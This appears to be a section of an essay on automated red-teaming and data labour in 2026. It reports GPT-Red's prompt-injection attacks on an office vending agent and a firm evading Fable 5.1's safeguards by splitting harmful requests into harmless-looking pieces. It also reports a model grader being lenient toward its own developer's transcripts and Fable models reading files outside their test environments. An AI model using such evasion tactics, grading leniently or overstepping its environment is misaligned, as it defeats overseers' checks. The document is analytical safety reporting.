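### How far automation had gone by late 2026

OpenAI compared GPT-Red with human red-teamers in a copy of an earlier prompt-injection contest, using scenarios that GPT-Red had not trained on. GPT-Red broke GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios, while the human red-teamers broke it in 13%. OpenAI's announcement doesn't give the time or number of attempts each side had, so persistence may explain part of the gap, though a real attacker could be just as persistent. GPT-Red also got the AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents and cancel another customer's order.

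An early version of GPT-Red discovered a new class of attack that worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1, so we can no longer assume that machines only repeat what people have already tried. GPT-5.6 Sol fails on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, but it was trained on GPT-Red's attacks and may do worse against an attacker that uses different methods.

Testing for prompt injection suits automation because success is easy to check, for example by looking at whether the agent uploaded a secret file. It is much harder to write a program to check whether a message would frighten an ex-partner.

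Anthropic still pays outside testers. One firm, Trajectory Labs, spent about 74 hours attacking Fable 5.1's safeguards and sent more than 6,500 requests. The safeguards blocked requests that stated the goal, so the testers split the job into pieces that looked harmless. In four sessions they produced a working exploit, but only by having a weaker model supply the missing parts. Anthropic says these attacks took a lot of manual work and weaker models could probably have done as much alone. Another firm, Gray Swan, used an automated attacker that had learned partly from techniques in the firm's public contests. The attacker extracted useful information on only two of 200 harmful or dual-use questions.

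People also write the starting points for automated tests. For longer conversations, Anthropic's policy experts describe a fictional user's persona, aims and tactics, and a Claude model plays that user. Anthropic used 16 descriptions to produce 160 conversations about influence operations. In the company's 2022 study, by contrast, crowdworkers typed every attack. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, an online summary of another Anthropic test, reports 2,300 sessions based on about 1,150 handwritten scenarios, with one model investigating and another scoring.

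Crowdwork has not disappeared either, and Anthropic's September card still mentions workers from data work platforms. OpenAI also kept using human testers for GPT-6 Astra, and its overview of the model mentions difficult test requests that came from human red-teaming.

### A dataset for $2.74

In November 2026, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka let a system called Dataset Factory find, build and publish datasets without a person approving each one. They report in *Operating an Agent-Driven Dataset Factory* (2026) that it published 14 in 81.53 hours. Each dataset is for a yes-or-no prediction task based on public records, such as predicting whether a medical device will be recalled within five years.

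One model searches the web for a source and proposes a task. Another writes code to build the dataset, and ordinary software runs the code and checks the files. A model then reviews whether the task makes sense and can accept it, reject it or send it back for repair. Of 54 candidates that got through the search stage, 37 had been put aside by the end, most because the code never produced a valid dataset. The system made 540 attempts across the stages, and 366 ended in a retry.

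All this cost about $38, including the failures, or roughly $2.74 per published dataset. Tattle's contributors earned almost that much for each prompt they wrote, but the comparison is unfair because the factory took its labels from records other people had already made, so nobody had to judge harm. The $2.74 also excludes the cost of collecting those records, developing the system and all human labour. If someone earning $15 an hour spent one hour checking each dataset, the cost per dataset would rise to $17.74, about 85% of it wages.

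An hour of checking might have been worthwhile for one dataset, which is about predicting whether a small company that wins its first early-stage research grant from a US agency will win a follow-up grant from that agency within four years. According to the published description, "no outcome field is used to select rows". But the code dropped companies with a later award whose phase was unknown, so a company's inclusion depended partly on what happened after the moment of prediction. Anyone making a real forecast couldn't know which companies to leave out.

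The reviewing model had the code and instructions to compare it with the rules for selecting companies, but not the full published description. It accepted the dataset and wrote, "Population matches the rule". Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka can't tell whether the missing text would have changed its answer. The case shows that a dataset can pass every automatic check, and even support a successful experiment, while its description is wrong, and nobody knows how many of the 14 are sound. It doesn't show that only a person could have found the error, because a model from a different developer caught the contradiction in a later review.

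People wrote the policy that let the factory publish without their approval. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka do not count policy, development or responsibility among the automated decisions.

### Were the sceptics right?

In *Organization Matters*, published in November 2025, 11 of 15 red-teamers had high hopes for automated tools but didn't rely on them. They described the tools as inaccurate, weak or unsuited to their needs. One said that recognising harmful content often takes human thinking. A few used AI for part of the job. One contractor's team had ChatGPT write many versions of misinformation from the web, which helped a small red team take the lead against a larger group of defenders.

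GPT-Red's results show that their complaint about weak tools is now out of date for attacks with a clear test of success. AI can also make people better attackers. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, 2026), 71 people tested a shopping chatbot with and without AI help. AI help raised their average attack success rate from 4.0% to 14.2% and led them to try a wider range of attacks.

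The doubts about judgement have held up better. In 2026, Wan and colleagues compared eight automatic judges, which gave quite different success rates for the same replies. Leaving the final decision to a person doesn't fully solve the problem. Park and colleagues found that people often accepted the AI's assessments and draft reports with little change, so the software in effect made many of the judgements.

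Gillespie and colleagues argue that full automation is unlikely because the judgements are contentious and public and regulatory standards keep changing. As models improve, this becomes a weaker argument about what they can do. A model may soon be as accurate as any crowdworker at predicting what most people in a given country would call harassment. But somebody would still have to decide which country's view should count and whether the majority's view should settle the matter. Tattle's contributors disputed this kind of decision.

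They also argue that the promise of automation distracts from the people now doing the work, and could divert money from the well-being of those who remain. Progress in 2026 gives no reason to drop this argument. Automation can spare people some disturbing material, but one Chinese red-teamer pointed out that workers were labelling such material to train the tools that might later protect them.

### Fewer workers, different workers or less visible ones

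Automating most of a task may not reduce the number of people who do it. Suppose workers label 100,000 messages at 60 an hour, which takes about 1,667 hours. The developer then automates 95% of the labelling but wants two million messages labelled. People still have to label 100,000, so their hours stay the same, or increase if the messages left to them are the hardest. If the developer wants only 300,000 messages, the human work falls to 250 hours and most of the workers lose their jobs. Human hours therefore fall unless demand for data grows enough to offset the automation.

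No published count of data workers shows whether automation is reducing their number, and layoffs are weak evidence because companies attribute them to other causes. Scale AI's interim chief executive attributed its July 2025 job cuts to hiring too many people too quickly, according to OODA Loop. In early December 2026, Scale laid off dozens more from the team that serves leading AI developers. Faisal (2026), in *Meta-Backed Scale AI Cuts Dozens of Frontier Data Jobs in Fresh Restructuring*, quotes a spokesman who said the company was still investing in that business and restructuring to suit its customers. Sama made workers redundant after losing a contract, and blamed lawsuits for its liquidation. Automation may have contributed in these cases, but a company that sells human labour has little reason to say so.

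There is better evidence that developers want different workers. Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI, as it wound down its work with Scale, was looking for vendors with more specialised data. The market for professionals who train models, which The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) also describes, is further evidence of this. *Inside the revolt at Meta's Applied AI unit* (Stan, 2026) reports that Meta drafted even some of its own engineers into labelling data, and that its chief technology officer called the reorganisation "atrocious".

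Red-teaming jobs are changing too. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) describes a system in which the operator states what to test, and an agent chooses from more than 45 attack strategies and runs the ones it chose. The operator no longer has to know the strategies or write the code. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) also predicts that red teaming will combine the speed of machines with human strategy.

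Such changes could keep total employment steady and still be very bad for the people who now do routine labelling. A lawyer in New York can take the new work at $400 an hour, but someone who labelled images for Sama in Nairobi probably can't.

The remaining workers may also become harder to see. *Human Work Behind AI Is Growing as Training Expands Into Real-World Tasks* (2026) claims that the work is growing and is less visible, but it is a press release from 1840 & Company, which sells outsourced labour. Developers' reports are better evidence that the work is less visible. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI gave the computing time it spent on automated attacks but not the number of people who also tested the model, so a reader could easily conclude that machines did nearly all of the testing.

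### Who answers when no person wrote the test?

Suppose one model defines harassment, another writes the attacks and a third labels the replies, and none accounts for a man who sends forty polite messages. A human labeller might have asked whether that was harassment, and an auditor could later find her question in the records or interview her about it. In an automated system, nobody raises the question unless a designer has included a step for doubtful cases.

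Bovens's four tests still apply, because the developer has to explain its conduct whatever tools it used. Automation makes this easier in one way. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka could reconstruct exactly what their reviewing model received and what it replied, and few human labelling projects keep records that good. Responsibility may also be easier to trace, because the people who wrote the factory's release policy in effect approved all 14 datasets in advance. Four practitioners interviewed by Park and colleagues wanted similar records of what an audit had covered and how to repeat a successful attack. They also wanted someone to evaluate the auditing agents.

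But automation removes potential witnesses. A red-teamer can tell a regulator or a newspaper that her boss wanted the defenders to win. Automated tests leave logs, and the developer usually decides who can see them.

Anthropic has tried using a model as an internal critic. It gave Claude Mythos 5 access to many of its staff's message channels and asked whether a draft of the alignment section in its September card was fair. The model called the draft accurate but listed some omissions, including two observations related to an incident that the card did report. Anthropic published the review and replied that it needed other parties' permission to describe the two observations. Readers therefore learned of gaps they wouldn't otherwise have known about. Still, Anthropic chose the reviewer, wrote its instructions and decided whether to publish its answer. Models may not be neutral graders either,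 since Mythos 5.1 marked transcripts slightly more leniently when told that Claude had written them.

In the same card, Anthropic acknowledges that outside evaluators, rather than its own alignment tests, had caught several recent incidents. The partner that caught Fable 5.1 reading files outside its test environment then searched its earlier results and found that Fable 5 had done the same.
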